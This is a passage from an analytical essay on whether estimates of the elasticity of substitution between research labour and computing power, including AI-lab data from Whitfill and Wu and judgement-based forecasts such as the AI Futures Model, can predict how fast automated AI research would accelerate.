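The objections so far assume that forecasters can measure cognitive labour by counting workers, but AI systems would also become cleverer and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

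That answer is hard to convert into a number of workers. With equal cost shares, a sixfold speed-up takes 36 times as many median researchers if ρ is 0 and about 100 times as many if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −0.4, no number is enough, because adding researchers can't produce more than a 5.7-fold speed-up. Either the eight researchers overestimated the value of talent, or ρ is above −0.4, or excellent researchers do something that average ones can't do in any number. Eight guesses are weak evidence for choosing among these explanations, though the last is easy to believe.

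One interpretation is that better thinking makes each experiment more useful. A researcher who designs test runs that yield twice as much information has in effect doubled K, the experimental input. This also doubles the ceiling, which is proportional to K. An economist who recorded only the number of staff and the amount of equipment would miss this effect, even though the measured σ could be accurate for extra staff of the same quality.

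The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Ho and Whitfill raise a similar objection about AI systems, saying that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would arguably change very little. For the same reason, Ord says that models in which AI only becomes cheaper to run describe a "labour explosion". Ord still regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could always put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent as well.

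Tadepalli handles quality by separating the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it can supply on those tasks. This is an improvement because adding copies of a weak model no longer makes up for tasks it can't do. But the approach replaces one extrapolation with two others. First, it assumes constant elasticities, so each 1 percent rise in the level of AI technology shrinks the human-only share of tasks by a fixed percentage, however advanced the technology already is. Tadepalli calls this assumption particularly important, and it implies that AI never takes over every task. Second, to measure progress on this share, Tadepalli has to assume a shape for the distribution of task lengths, including tasks much longer than those in the data.

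It's unclear which way quality changes the forecast. Davidson takes it as a reason to raise ρ. Ho and Whitfill agree that the returns to intelligence might be very high, but say intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than computing power adjusted for software efficiency. If so, an explosion in the number of AI workers would come with a smaller gain in their quality.

Speed raises a similar problem. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's AI companies, but the same total computing power. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make correspondingly more.

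In a CES function with σ below one, increasing cognitive labour speeds up research by less than a proportional cut slows it down. If ρ is −0.4, cutting cognitive labour to a hundredth of today's level slows research by a factor of 26, while raising it to a hundred times today's level speeds research up by a factor of only 3.9. The two factors are equal only if ρ is 0. Someone who believes in a bottleneck can therefore agree that the slow company would do terribly and still expect little from the fast one. The comparison is more useful as a challenge to that person, who then has to explain why the returns to thinking should drop so sharply just above the level of today's companies.

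### What the estimates can still contribute

The sceptical case is weakest for the early part of takeoff. After a tenfold increase in cognitive labour, the general requirements alone put output between 1 and 5.5 times today's. If σ is 0.7 over the first doubling, the range narrows to between 1.4 and 3.7, and the upper bound falls to 2.7 if σ never exceeds one. A forecaster who assumes a constant σ gets 2.4 at σ = 0.7 and 3.2 at σ = 1, an acceptably small difference.

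Davidson suggests that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make no big difference while cognitive labour is up to a thousand times the human contribution. That range seems too wide, because at a thousandfold the CES formula gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0.

A tenfold increase could matter a great deal. In the earlier example with σ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, software progress stopped accelerating after a 2.6-fold improvement, just outside the range of a typical study. If σ in AI research were similar to σ in factories, existing estimates could help us judge whether an explosion would start.

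On the other hand, AI companies might skip the early part. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power is available to run them, not on the size of the human staff. If a company with a thousand researchers could suddenly run a million equally good AI copies, its research workforce would go through about ten doublings on the first day, and the first σ relevant to it would be one that no economist had measured.

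The published estimates also provide some evidence about whether research has an essential input at all. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that some input caps research below a hundredfold speed-up, and that inputs look like complements over modest changes in 90 percent of activities with such a cap and 60 percent of those without one. Finding a σ below one then raises the probability of a cap from 50 to 60 percent. These percentages are invented, but the shift would be large only if inputs rarely looked like complements in activities without a cap, and there is no particular reason to think that. More estimates of the same kind add little, because the 2,419 that Knoblach and colleagues combined all concern capital and labour in one country, which for this purpose makes them closer to one observation than to thousands. The history of computers probably deserves more weight than most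 of them because it covers a far larger change in quantity.

Petith goes further and argues that data from inside the observed range can support conclusions about ratios outside it if a theory connects the two. In Petith's preliminary model, producers choose each new technique to maximise current output, and more productive techniques allow less substitution. Over time σ converges either to zero or to one, depending on where the economy starts. If economists saw σ converging to one today, Petith says, they would have evidence about its value at ratios no economy has reached.

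The principle is sound, and the sceptics' argument does need the premise that no such theory is available. But Petith's model is a weak candidate. It has two inputs in fixed supply, and its two possible long-run outcomes imply speed-ups of 1 and 1,000 for a millionfold increase. Growiec and Muck also find that σ in the United States has declined since the 1980s, which doesn't look like convergence on one.

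The last reply is that a forecaster has to start from some belief, and ignoring the estimates doesn't produce a neutral one. Three forecasters might all think that σ is constant and between 0.4 and 1, and claim to know nothing else. The first treats every value of σ in that range as equally likely, and gets a median forecast of a 5-fold speed-up for a millionfold increase. The second treats every value of ρ from −1.5 to 0 as equally likely, and gets 2.5-fold. The third spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude of the speed-up itself, and gets 40-fold. Their forecasts differ by up to a factor of 16, despite the same information, because each forecaster spread belief evenly over a different quantity.

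This is a good reason to use the estimates, but it doesn't make them more informative. Starting from a factory σ of 0.7 is better than starting from a scale chosen by accident, but a forecaster who does so should still put a good deal of probability on speed-ups a hundred times larger than the one it implies.

The claim that existing estimates say almost nothing about takeoff is close to true for the pace of research after a millionfold increase. Even the best possible study of one doubling would only cut the upper limit from 500,000 to 290,000, and no existing study measures what better or faster thinkers would add. The claim is too strong for the beginning of takeoff, because a good estimate of σ near today's mix would help to show whether progress speeds up at all. The published estimates' main weakness at that stage is that most come from factories and national economies instead of AI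 companies.

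## Does the history of AI labs fit a constant elasticity?

AI research is the one field whose input mix has already changed by several orders of magnitude. A comment on Davidson's note gives rough estimates for the 13 years after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped to set off the current boom. The computing power available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold, while the labour in frontier AI research grew between 1,000- and 10,000-fold. Computing power per researcher therefore rose by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The upper figure is almost seventeen doublings, whereas a typical study of factories covers one doubling.

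The history also covers the direction in which AI would shift the mix of research labor and computing power. In 2012 there were up to 100,000 times as many researchers per unit of computing power as in 2025. If AI systems supplied 100,000 times as much research labor on 2025 hardware, the mix would return to that of 2012, which researchers have already worked with.

### A test based on spending

If AI research follows a CES function, this history should have left a mark on budgets. For a producer that minimises its costs,

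(spending on K) / (spending on L) = [α/(1−α)] × (K/L)^ρ

where K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. With ρ = −0.4, a 100,000-fold rise in computing power per researcher should cut spending on computing power relative to wages a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold rise should cut it 40-fold. The comment points out that AI companies appear to have done the opposite and put more of their money into chips.

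According to The Information, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024. If ρ had been −0.4 throughout, a lab with the 2012 mix of computing power and researchers would have spent about $140 on computing power for every dollar of wages. One percent more researchers would then have raised its output by less than 0.01 percent, which is hard to believe of a period in which three people built AlexNet.

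Davidson found the objection convincing against a CES function in raw computing power, and took it as another reason to put ρ above −0.2. But the test also counts against negative values in that range. At ρ = −0.2, relative spending on computing power should have fallen tenfold, and at −0.1 about threefold. If it did not fall at all, ρ was zero or higher.

### Cheaper computing and better researchers

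Computing power has become far cheaper relative to wages, so labs would have bought more of it per researcher at any σ above zero. The large change in the ratio is therefore not evidence in itself, as the simplest version of the objection assumes. The fall in price doesn't undermine the spending test, because spending is price multiplied by quantity. For a lab with ρ = −0.4 to want 100,000 times more computing power per researcher, the relative price of computing power would have to fall ten-million-fold. If relative spending stayed level, the relative price fell only 100,000-fold, and if labs moved their budgets towards chips, it fell by less.

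Faster laptops and better software may also have made researchers more effective, which in a CES function is equivalent to having more researchers. But to keep relative spending constant at a negative ρ, each researcher's effectiveness would have had to grow as fast as computing power per researcher, by a factor of 2.4 every year for 13 years. Programming tools are unlikely to have achieved that before AI systems could write code. Better algorithms were also making each unit of computing power more effective over the same period, so researchers' effectiveness would have had to grow even faster.

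Another possibility is that extra experiments partly duplicate one another. If useful information grew only with the square root of computing power, a 100-million-fold increase in computing power would yield 10,000 times as much information, which matches the upper estimate for labour. The effective ratio would then not have changed, so the history would fit any σ. However, the only reason to choose the square root is that it gives the desired result.

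### Near-frontier experiments

A better-motivated reply is that researchers need experiments, and these have grown along with the models. Because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, labs may need near-frontier experiments, which are test runs whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest current training run. If that fraction is 1 percent, a lab with five times as much computing power as its largest run needs can carry out 500 of them. Labs have enormously increased both their total computing power and the size of their largest runs, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can carry out may hardly have changed.

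In response to the comment, Davidson guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments had fallen slightly over a decade. Research labour had grown perhaps 100-fold, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated effort and lower average quality. With ρ = −0.4 and equal cost shares at the start, a tenfold rise in labour per experiment lowers labour's share of spending from 50 to 28 percent. Labs would shift spending towards computing power, as they seem to have done, and additional researchers would still be somewhat useful. This shift is therefore evidence that labour and the other input are substitutes if that input is raw computing power, but complements if it is near-frontier experiments.

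In the original note for Forethought, Davidson already argued against treating near-frontier experiments as essential, partly because labs might extrapolate from smaller runs. Davidson adds that the world can run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI computing power, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

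*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects growth rates that support the claim that near-frontier experiments have become fewer. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates had held for a decade, the number of near-frontier experiments worldwide would have fallen by a factor of between 7 and 64. A defender of constant elasticity can answer that companies learn mostly from their own experiments. A company that raises its budget per model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale for half the cost of the final training run.

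The claim about progress is harder to answer, at least if σ is close to zero. A lab with a fixed number of experiments would then have had a constant research input for ten years, however many people it hired. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, training algorithms improve threefold a year, or 59,000-fold over a decade. If each 1 percent gain makes further gains 0.4 percent harder (β = 0.4), progress at the end of the decade should have been 81 times slower than at the start. Even with β = 0.1, it should have been three times slower. Steady progress therefore suggests that the extra researchers helped, unless ideas barely get harder to find. The test is weaker if some of the measured gains came from larger models rather than research, and there is evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small.

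The choice of input also changes the forecast directly. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on its hardware, but Forethought points out that it can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If both inputs double, their ratio stays the same and σ no longer matters. Progress then accelerates whenever β is below one. The ratio does not stay the same if the input is near-frontier experiments, because a lab that uses every gain to train a more capable model also has to run more demanding tests. A lab could stop improving its largest model for a while and spend the gains on more experiments, which would work as long as findings about models of that level carried over to better ones.

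### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ under both definitions, using data from AI companies. Theirs is the first estimate for the field the forecasts are about. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. These periods add up to 25 yearly observations, though the regressions use 27. They adjust all prices for inflation and assume that AI systems did no research before 2025. They had to piece together most of the quantities they needed because these are not public.

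| Quantity | Source | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (H) | PitchBook headcounts, about one a year | Includes operations and product staff |
| Training computing power (T) | Epoch AI's list of notable models, summed for each year | Repeats the previous year if a lab released no major model |
| Research computing power (K) | One third of T | Applies one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024, to every lab and year |
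| Pay (w) | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Assumes that salary is 40 percent of total pay |
| Price of computing power (r) | Cloud rental prices per calculation | Guesses which chips each lab used |

The first regression is the standard one, with staff as the measure of cognitive labour. Each lab also gets its own constant, which absorbs lasting differences between labs. For the second version, they replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to K/T. The price of an experiment is then proportional to rT, since larger models need larger tests. Substituting both into the standard equation gives

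ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

The only difference is the extra term for training computing power. The following table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
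| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted price of computing power | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

If σ is 2.58 and cost shares are equal today, a millionfold increase in cognitive labour would make research about 320,000 times faster. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra cognitive labour adds nothing. The standard errors in the table are probably too small, because they leave out uncertainty in the underlying data. When Whitfill and Wu simulate that uncertainty, the full-sample standard errors rise to 0.66 for the estimate of 2.58 and 0.42 for the estimate of −0.10. Raising −0.10 by two of these standard errors gives a σ of about 0.73, at which research could become at most about 7 times faster, however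 much cognitive labour grew. Lowering 2.58 by two gives about 1.27, at which the millionfold increase would make research about 49,000 times faster.

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the last row of the table is an exception. It adjusts for algorithmic efficiency, which they assumed doubles every eight months. A reader had pointed out that better algorithms make each unit of research computing power go further, so its effective price has fallen faster than its rental price. With this adjustment, the estimate for raw computing power falls below one, and the predicted speed-up for a millionfold increase drops to about 76, with a ceiling above 300.

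The adjustment appears to change only the price of computing power, not the quantity. If each calculation accomplishes more, labs also have more effective computing power per researcher than the raw figures show. Adding the same gain to both sides of the regression moves an estimate of 2.58 towards one but can't take it below that. A rough calculation from the two published estimates gives about 1.5, and at that value research would still speed up about 130,000-fold.

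### What the near-frontier estimate measures

Imputing research computing power causes a more serious problem for the second column. Because K is always one third of T in these data, ln K and ln T differ only by a constant, and the second regression has the same variable on both sides. Once the regression holds T fixed, only the number of staff can vary on the left. The estimate of σ is therefore the same, with the sign reversed, as one from relating staff numbers to pay, chip prices and training computing power. It contains no independent information about how much any lab experimented. The regression explains 98 percent of the variation largely because it has the same variable on both sides.

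Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they in effect assume a constant number of near-frontier experiments, and that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They defend the estimate by arguing that if raw computing power were the right input, adding T to the regression should not change σ, but it changes σ enormously. This is a weak test with imputed data, because any error in T enters both sides of the equation.

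An estimate near zero also conflicts with the labs' growth. If σ is zero and the number of experiments is constant, the equation implies that a lab's staff should also be constant, because extra people would add nothing. By Whitfill and Wu's figures, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The near-frontier definition may still be right, but −0.10 is a poor estimate of σ under that definition.

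A calculation with round numbers gives a more believable figure. Suppose that over 13 years research and training computing power both grew 100-million-fold, research staff grew 1,000-fold, and, as an assumption for illustration, computing power became 100 times cheaper relative to pay. Raw computing power per researcher then rose by five orders of magnitude while its relative price fell by two, so σ is 5/2, or 2.5. Under the near-frontier definition, the number of experiments stayed the same, so staff per experiment rose by three orders of magnitude. The price of an experiment relative to a researcher rose by six, because runs became 100 million times larger and computing power only 100 times cheaper, so σ is 3/6, or 0.5.

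Both values are for the same labs, budgets and prices. For a millionfold increase in cognitive labour, the first gives a speed-up of about 320,000 and the second a speed-up of 2. If staff grew 10,000-fold instead, the two elasticities would be 2 and 0.67. The near-frontier figures are similar to the estimates from manufacturing, which gives mild support to work that used those estimates.

### Bad data and bad definitions

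The ratio behind the research figures could be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went into final training runs, and 90 percent into experiments. That is nine units of experiment for each unit of final training, while Whitfill and Wu assume a third of a unit. Other estimates give similar proportions for Chinese companies and for a family of openly documented models. The two accounts probably separate training from research differently, since much of what a company books as training may be experimental.

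The estimates of training computing power also look too low. One reader calculated that they imply OpenAI used about $30 million of research computing in 2023 and 2024, but the company reportedly spent $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that this need not bias σ. In a regression on logarithms, multiplying every research figure by the same number only shifts the constant, and a separate constant for each lab allows the multiplier to differ between labs.

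The reply is correct, but it assumes the multiplier stayed unrelated to prices while OpenAI grew from a small non-profit into a company that trains some of the world's largest models. Suppose the true ratio of research to training computing power changed by a factor of 27 (nine divided by one third) over the 13 years of the round-number example. σ would be 1.8 for raw computing power and 0.74 for near-frontier experiments if the ratio fell, and 3.2 and 0.26 if it rose. Even with an error that large, the estimate for raw computing power stays above one and the estimate for near-frontier experiments stays below one, so the definition of the input matters more here than the quality of the data.

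Other problems are harder to quantify. The method assumes that labs buy the cheapest combination of inputs at market prices. One commenter guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. If so, something other than wages limits hiring, perhaps the difficulty of training and managing new staff. Whitfill agreed that such costs, or bulk discounts on chips, could bias the estimate. Employees also receive much of their pay in shares, whose value has risen enormously, but the data are based on a fixed relation between salary and total pay. The sample of four companies is also too small for the standard errors to be reliable.

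### Substitution or technical change?

Better accounts from every lab would remove most of these problems but would not settle the value of σ. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that nobody can recover σ from a history of output, inputs and marginal products alone, because technical progress that favours one input ("biased" progress) can look exactly like substitution.

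In a CES function, a change that makes computing power more effective relative to researchers has the same effect on spending shares as an increase in its quantity. Between any two dates,

change in log relative spending = ρ × (change in log K/L + b)

where b is the change in the logarithm of that relative effectiveness. An economist can observe relative spending and K/L, but not b. For almost any ρ, some value of b makes the equation hold exactly, and the same is true of each later pair of dates. A longer history therefore adds one unknown for every new equation.

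In the round-number example, relative spending on computing power rose by three orders of magnitude and K/L by five, so ρ = 3/(5 + b) in base-ten logarithms. The table gives the σ that fits this history exactly under different assumptions about b, and the speed-up that σ implies if cost shares are equal today.

| Effectiveness of computing power relative to researchers | σ | Output at 1,000,000 times the cognitive labour |
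|---|---|---|
| Rises a millionfold | 1.4 | 86,000 |
| Unchanged | 2.5 | 320,000 |
| Falls a millionfold | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Falls 100-million-fold | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The dispute over the right input is an example of this problem. Measuring raw computing power and ignoring technical change amounts to setting b to zero. Counting near-frontier experiments amounts to assuming that a unit of computing power has become 100 million times less useful for research, because the models being tested have grown that much. The first row is roughly what a threefold annual improvement in algorithms would produce over 13 years if it reduced the computing power each experiment needs and nothing else changed. Each assumption is plausible, but the last two imply opposite changes in how useful computing power is for research.

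Economists usually assume the problem away. According to *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018), a much larger literature estimates σ while assuming that technical change favours neither input. This approximation is tolerable for a factory over a few years but poor for AI labs, where the size of a useful experiment may have changed by eight orders of magnitude.

The alternative is to find price changes that have nothing to do with technology, as Oberfield and Raval did for factories. Whitfill and Wu attempt something similar with the local wages of skilled workers, reasoning that wages in a city have little influence on how a global AI company does research. That may be true, but because each lab has its own constant, the estimate relies only on changes within labs over time, and local wages, algorithms and training runs all changed together over the decade. The instrument's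 strength is also borderline in the near-frontier version, where the usual measure is 9.9 and a common rule of thumb is at least 10.

### What seventeen doublings can settle

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive", so Whitfill and Wu are partly judging their own work. The group also considers it unclear whether experiments need more computing power as training runs grow. Everything above suggests that this question matters more than any refinement of the regression.

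How much of takeoff lies inside the historical range depends on whether the right input is raw computing power or near-frontier experiments. If it is raw computing power, research has already taken place at up to 100,000 times today's ratio of thinking to experiments, and most of the range that forecasters care about needs no extrapolation. The sceptics' main complaint would then be much weaker, and the spending test would count heavily against a low ceiling. If it is near-frontier experiments, the ratio has been rising since 2012, so today's ratio is the highest observed and all of takeoff lies beyond it.

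The history rules out a constant σ well below one if raw computing power is the essential input and technical change has no large bias. Epoch AI's argument therefore needs something like the near-frontier definition, which makes it vulnerable to improvements in experimental method. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab that can learn as much from a run at a thousandth of full scale as from a full-scale run has a thousand times as many useful experiments. As long as researchers' skill at learning from smaller runs stays constant, it affects neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers became a thousand times better at it, the ceiling would rise a thousandfold, from 2 to 2,000 at σ = 0.5.

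## Can the limit at extreme input ratios be judged directly?

The formula for the ceiling also works in reverse. A forecaster who has a view on how fast research could go with unlimited cognitive labour can solve for the substitution parameter:

ρ = ln α / ln(ceiling)

With α = 0.5, a ceiling of 10 implies a ρ of about −0.30, a ceiling of 30 implies −0.20, and a ceiling of 100 implies −0.15. The calculation doesn't require data from factories or AI labs.

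Davidson uses this procedure in the note for Forethought to test the published estimates. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of "maximally superintelligent" researchers joined the field today and computing power stayed the same. He finds a ceiling below 10-fold implausible, which rules out ρ below −0.3, and a ceiling below 30-fold somewhat implausible, which counts against ρ below −0.2. These judgments set the lower end of his range of −0.2 to 0. They can't set the upper end, because at ρ = 0 the speed-up has no ceiling. The range is part of the basis for his 10 to 40 percent chance of a large software intelligence explosion.

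His reasons come from talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant help. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones, optimise every layer of software and think of better algorithms. Most of these options have no close parallel in a washing machine factory, so he expects manufacturing estimates to overstate the bottleneck. He grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling and defend it.

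### Adding up the gains

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give numerical estimates for a similar list. They first consider a superhuman coder, an AI system that writes research code as well as the best human but much faster and in many copies. People still choose the experiments. The largest gain comes from concentrating computing power. If a company today gave its best team all its chips instead of a fifth of them, the team might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could work about five times as fast.

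They estimate this gain at 1.5- to 3-fold for research as a whole. Smaller experiments contribute a further factor of 1.2 to 2, less waste another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5. After a small deduction for blind spots that all the copies share, the product is 5.8, and they forecast 5.

When they extend the list to AI systems that also choose the experiments, the product is 417, which they say "feels too high". They forecast 25 instead, based on surveys. Each item on the list looks reasonable, so the problem is probably in multiplying them, because two methods often save the same computing power. Davidson doesn't multiply his list, but his sense that a ceiling below 10 is implausible rests on the same kind of reasoning.

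Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that, with full superintelligence, software would progress at 2,000 times the human-only pace without any increase in computing power for training. In a CES function with α = 0.5, this pace is possible only if ρ is above −0.09.

### Asking AI researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on interviews with five AI researchers in March 2024. They imagined a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour (30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast) while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the researchers' estimates of the resulting pace of AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times today's, with a geometric mean of about 5.

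The researchers estimated overall AI progress, including the part from larger training runs, so Kokotajlo and Lifland double the answer to isolate software progress. The interviewees also estimated individual gains, such as from fewer bugs or better priorities, which multiply to about 14. The table shows what each version implies with equal cost shares.

| Version of the answers | Speed-up at 900 times the labour | Implied ρ | Implied ceiling |
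|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 5 | −0.39 | 6 |
| Direct answers, doubled to isolate software | 10 | −0.20 | about 30 |
| Individual gains, multiplied | 14 | −0.14 | about 160 |

The first row nearly matches Epoch AI's value from manufacturing, the second is at the edge of Davidson's range, and the third is well inside it. So the same five people can support either side, depending on how the forecaster words the question and adjusts the answer.

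Kokotajlo and Lifland also ran the survey that Davidson cites, between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much would be gained by replacing median researchers with top ones. The median estimate in the published version is 6.25-fold, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4-fold beforehand. Because real companies already employ some excellent people, they attribute only half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to upgrading the actual staff, which leaves a factor of 2.5. This is a better question than one about trillions of superintelligences because the respondents had worked with both kinds of researcher, but the sample is small and made up of the forecasters' friends.

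Their most useful step replaces a question about more labour with one about less computing power. If everyone at a lab works 30 times as fast on the same hardware, each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own time. The lab then progresses 30 times as fast as today's lab would with a thirtieth of its chips, a case much closer to researchers' experience. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that losing 90 percent of their computing power would slow their progress to 0.6 times its present rate (the median answer), and that having ten times as much would raise it to 1.18 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the first figure to 0.4 for frontier labs, extrapolate to 0.22 for a 30-fold cut, and multiply by 30 to get a speed-up of about 7.

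Without assuming equal cost shares, the two medians from that poll give a ρ of about −0.58 and an α of about 0.12, which imply a ceiling of 38. With these values, thinking and computing power are strong complements, but the ceiling is high because computing power accounts for little of these researchers' output. The poll covered only six people, whose work needs relatively little computing, so it can't settle anything about frontier labs. But it does show a gap in Davidson's argument, because a high ceiling implies a ρ near zero only if experiments already account for about half of research costs.

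### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the earlier forecast with a larger model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Only some of its parameters rest on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of its equations is a CES function for "experiment throughput", the rate at which a lab gets experiments done. The inputs are computing power for experiments, raised to the power 0.65, and coding labour, raised to a power of about 0.5. These exponents allow for diminishing returns, so a millionfold increase in coders counts as only a thousandfold increase in labour. The median value of ρ is −0.155. With equal cost shares, a millionfold increase in coding labour would then raise throughput 13-fold, compared with 43-fold under the ordinary CES function with the same ρ.

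The forecasters set the equation's parameters from judgements about extreme cases, such as a lab with ten times more or less computing power or with unlimited coding labour. Their 90 percent interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to 201 times. At equal cost shares, the ends of that interval correspond to ρ values of −1 and −0.13. Davidson quotes a range of −1.2 to −0.15 from economists. The forecasters are therefore nearly as uncertain about ρ after judging the limit directly as they would have been using the factory estimates.

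In this model, research effort can keep growing after throughput reaches its ceiling, because effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and AI systems' taste keeps improving as they become more capable. In 38 percent of simulations, better taste alone makes progress accelerate.

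Separating taste from coding is sensible, because better ideas and more programmers help in different ways, but it adds another extrapolation. A commenter points out that the model implies someone nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, and has no idea whether that is right. The forecasters can reply that their rule fits a survey of 12 people fairly well within the human range, and that the full model puts limits on taste, but neither point gives much reason to trust the figure of 50.

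The same commenter doubts that the CES function holds at such extreme amounts of labour and computing power. The judgements behind it concern human researchers with more resources, whereas a superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less computing power. Lifland partly allows for such changes by adjusting the model's forecast. The model gives a 43 percent chance that AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under three years, and Lifland raises this to 60 percent. One of the two main reasons is that labs with vast amounts of labour would move to research that needs less computing power, a shift the model leaves out.

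Another objection, raised by a commenter on Davidson's note for Forethought, is that taste may depend on experiments. The commenter argues that researchers acquire taste by seeing results, and that it loses value as the field moves on. If so, multiplying throughput by taste understates the bottleneck. Davidson answers that AI systems can learn from all their copies. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might see 10 of them and an AI system all 1,000. That one-time gain could be large, but no AI system can learn from more experiments than the lab runs.

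METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes a Cobb-Douglas function for labour and computing power, which avoids the judgement. The choice matters little at first. With equal cost shares, a tenfold increase in labour gives a speed-up of 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9 with a ρ of −0.155. After a hundredfold increase, the figures are 10 and 6.7.

### One slow researcher and an abacus

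Some participants in the discussion of Davidson's note tried to refute a low ceiling with thought experiments. One imagines a world with all of today's computing power but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical AI company employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could use Epoch AI's value of ρ to argue that billions of superintelligences would make research only a few times faster. Today's companies are vastly faster than Bob, so his argument must be wrong. In another version, today's staff have one person with an abacus instead of chips, and they could argue just as confidently that modern computers would hardly help.

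Davidson replies that the low ceiling applies only to a lab that isn't already short of one input. Bob would have too little labour to use more chips, and the staff with the abacus would have too little compute to use more colleagues. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose today's company has 1,000 researchers, so Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its cognitive labour. With ρ = −0.4 and equal cost shares at today's mix, Bob's research runs at about 1/1,900 of today's pace, and labour's cost share is 98 percent. Unlimited labour would speed up Bob's research about 11,000-fold, while the same formula limits today's company to a 5.7-fold speed-up.

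So Bob and the abacus are compatible with a negative ρ, but they show that the argument depends heavily on the claim that both inputs matter about equally today. That would be a striking coincidence, because computing power has grown so much faster than labour. Davidson supports the claim by pointing out that labs pay top researchers very well and that researchers keep asking for more computing power. One commenter objected that salaries weren't that high, and that famous hires also help to attract investors. Another later noted that pay had risen to within a factor of ten of spending on computing power, at least at Meta. This is decent evidence that neither input is worthless at the margin, but it doesn't establish an α of 0.5.

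One commenter proposes a less extreme example, a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guesses that this company would be about ten times slower, and infers that one with faster and better employees than OpenAI's would be at least ten times faster. As with the slow corporation discussed earlier, the slowdown and speedup are not symmetric if ρ is negative. The slow company might also suffer because its methods suit a lab with more people, whereas a company that had always been short of labour would have found better ones.

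Davidson considers this the best argument against treating near-frontier experiments as the essential input. If they were essential, he reasons, the slow company would have more computing power than it could use, but extra computing power would surely still help it search automatically over model designs. He seems to concede too much. With ρ = −0.4, a tenfold cut in labour lowers experiments' share of costs from 50 to 28 percent, so extra experiments would still be quite valuable. They would become nearly worthless only after a far larger cut in labour.

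Davidson's other example is evolution, which produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error with almost no thought. Taken literally, a CES function with negative ρ rules this out, because output falls to zero without cognitive labour. But takeoff would have the opposite input ratio, with abundant cognitive labour and few experiments. Even if a lab could replace thought with brute-force search, it might not be able to replace experiments with thought.

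One commenter suggests a model with this asymmetry, in which more computing power always speeds up research but labour multiplies the pace only up to a fixed maximum. This would allow a ceiling of ten today without implying that computers could never have improved much on the abacus. It also implies that if a lab kept expanding both inputs together, extra labour would eventually be worthless. The commenter finds that a bit wild. Davidson doesn't, because very small experiments may teach researchers nothing about very large models, and there may be a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment.

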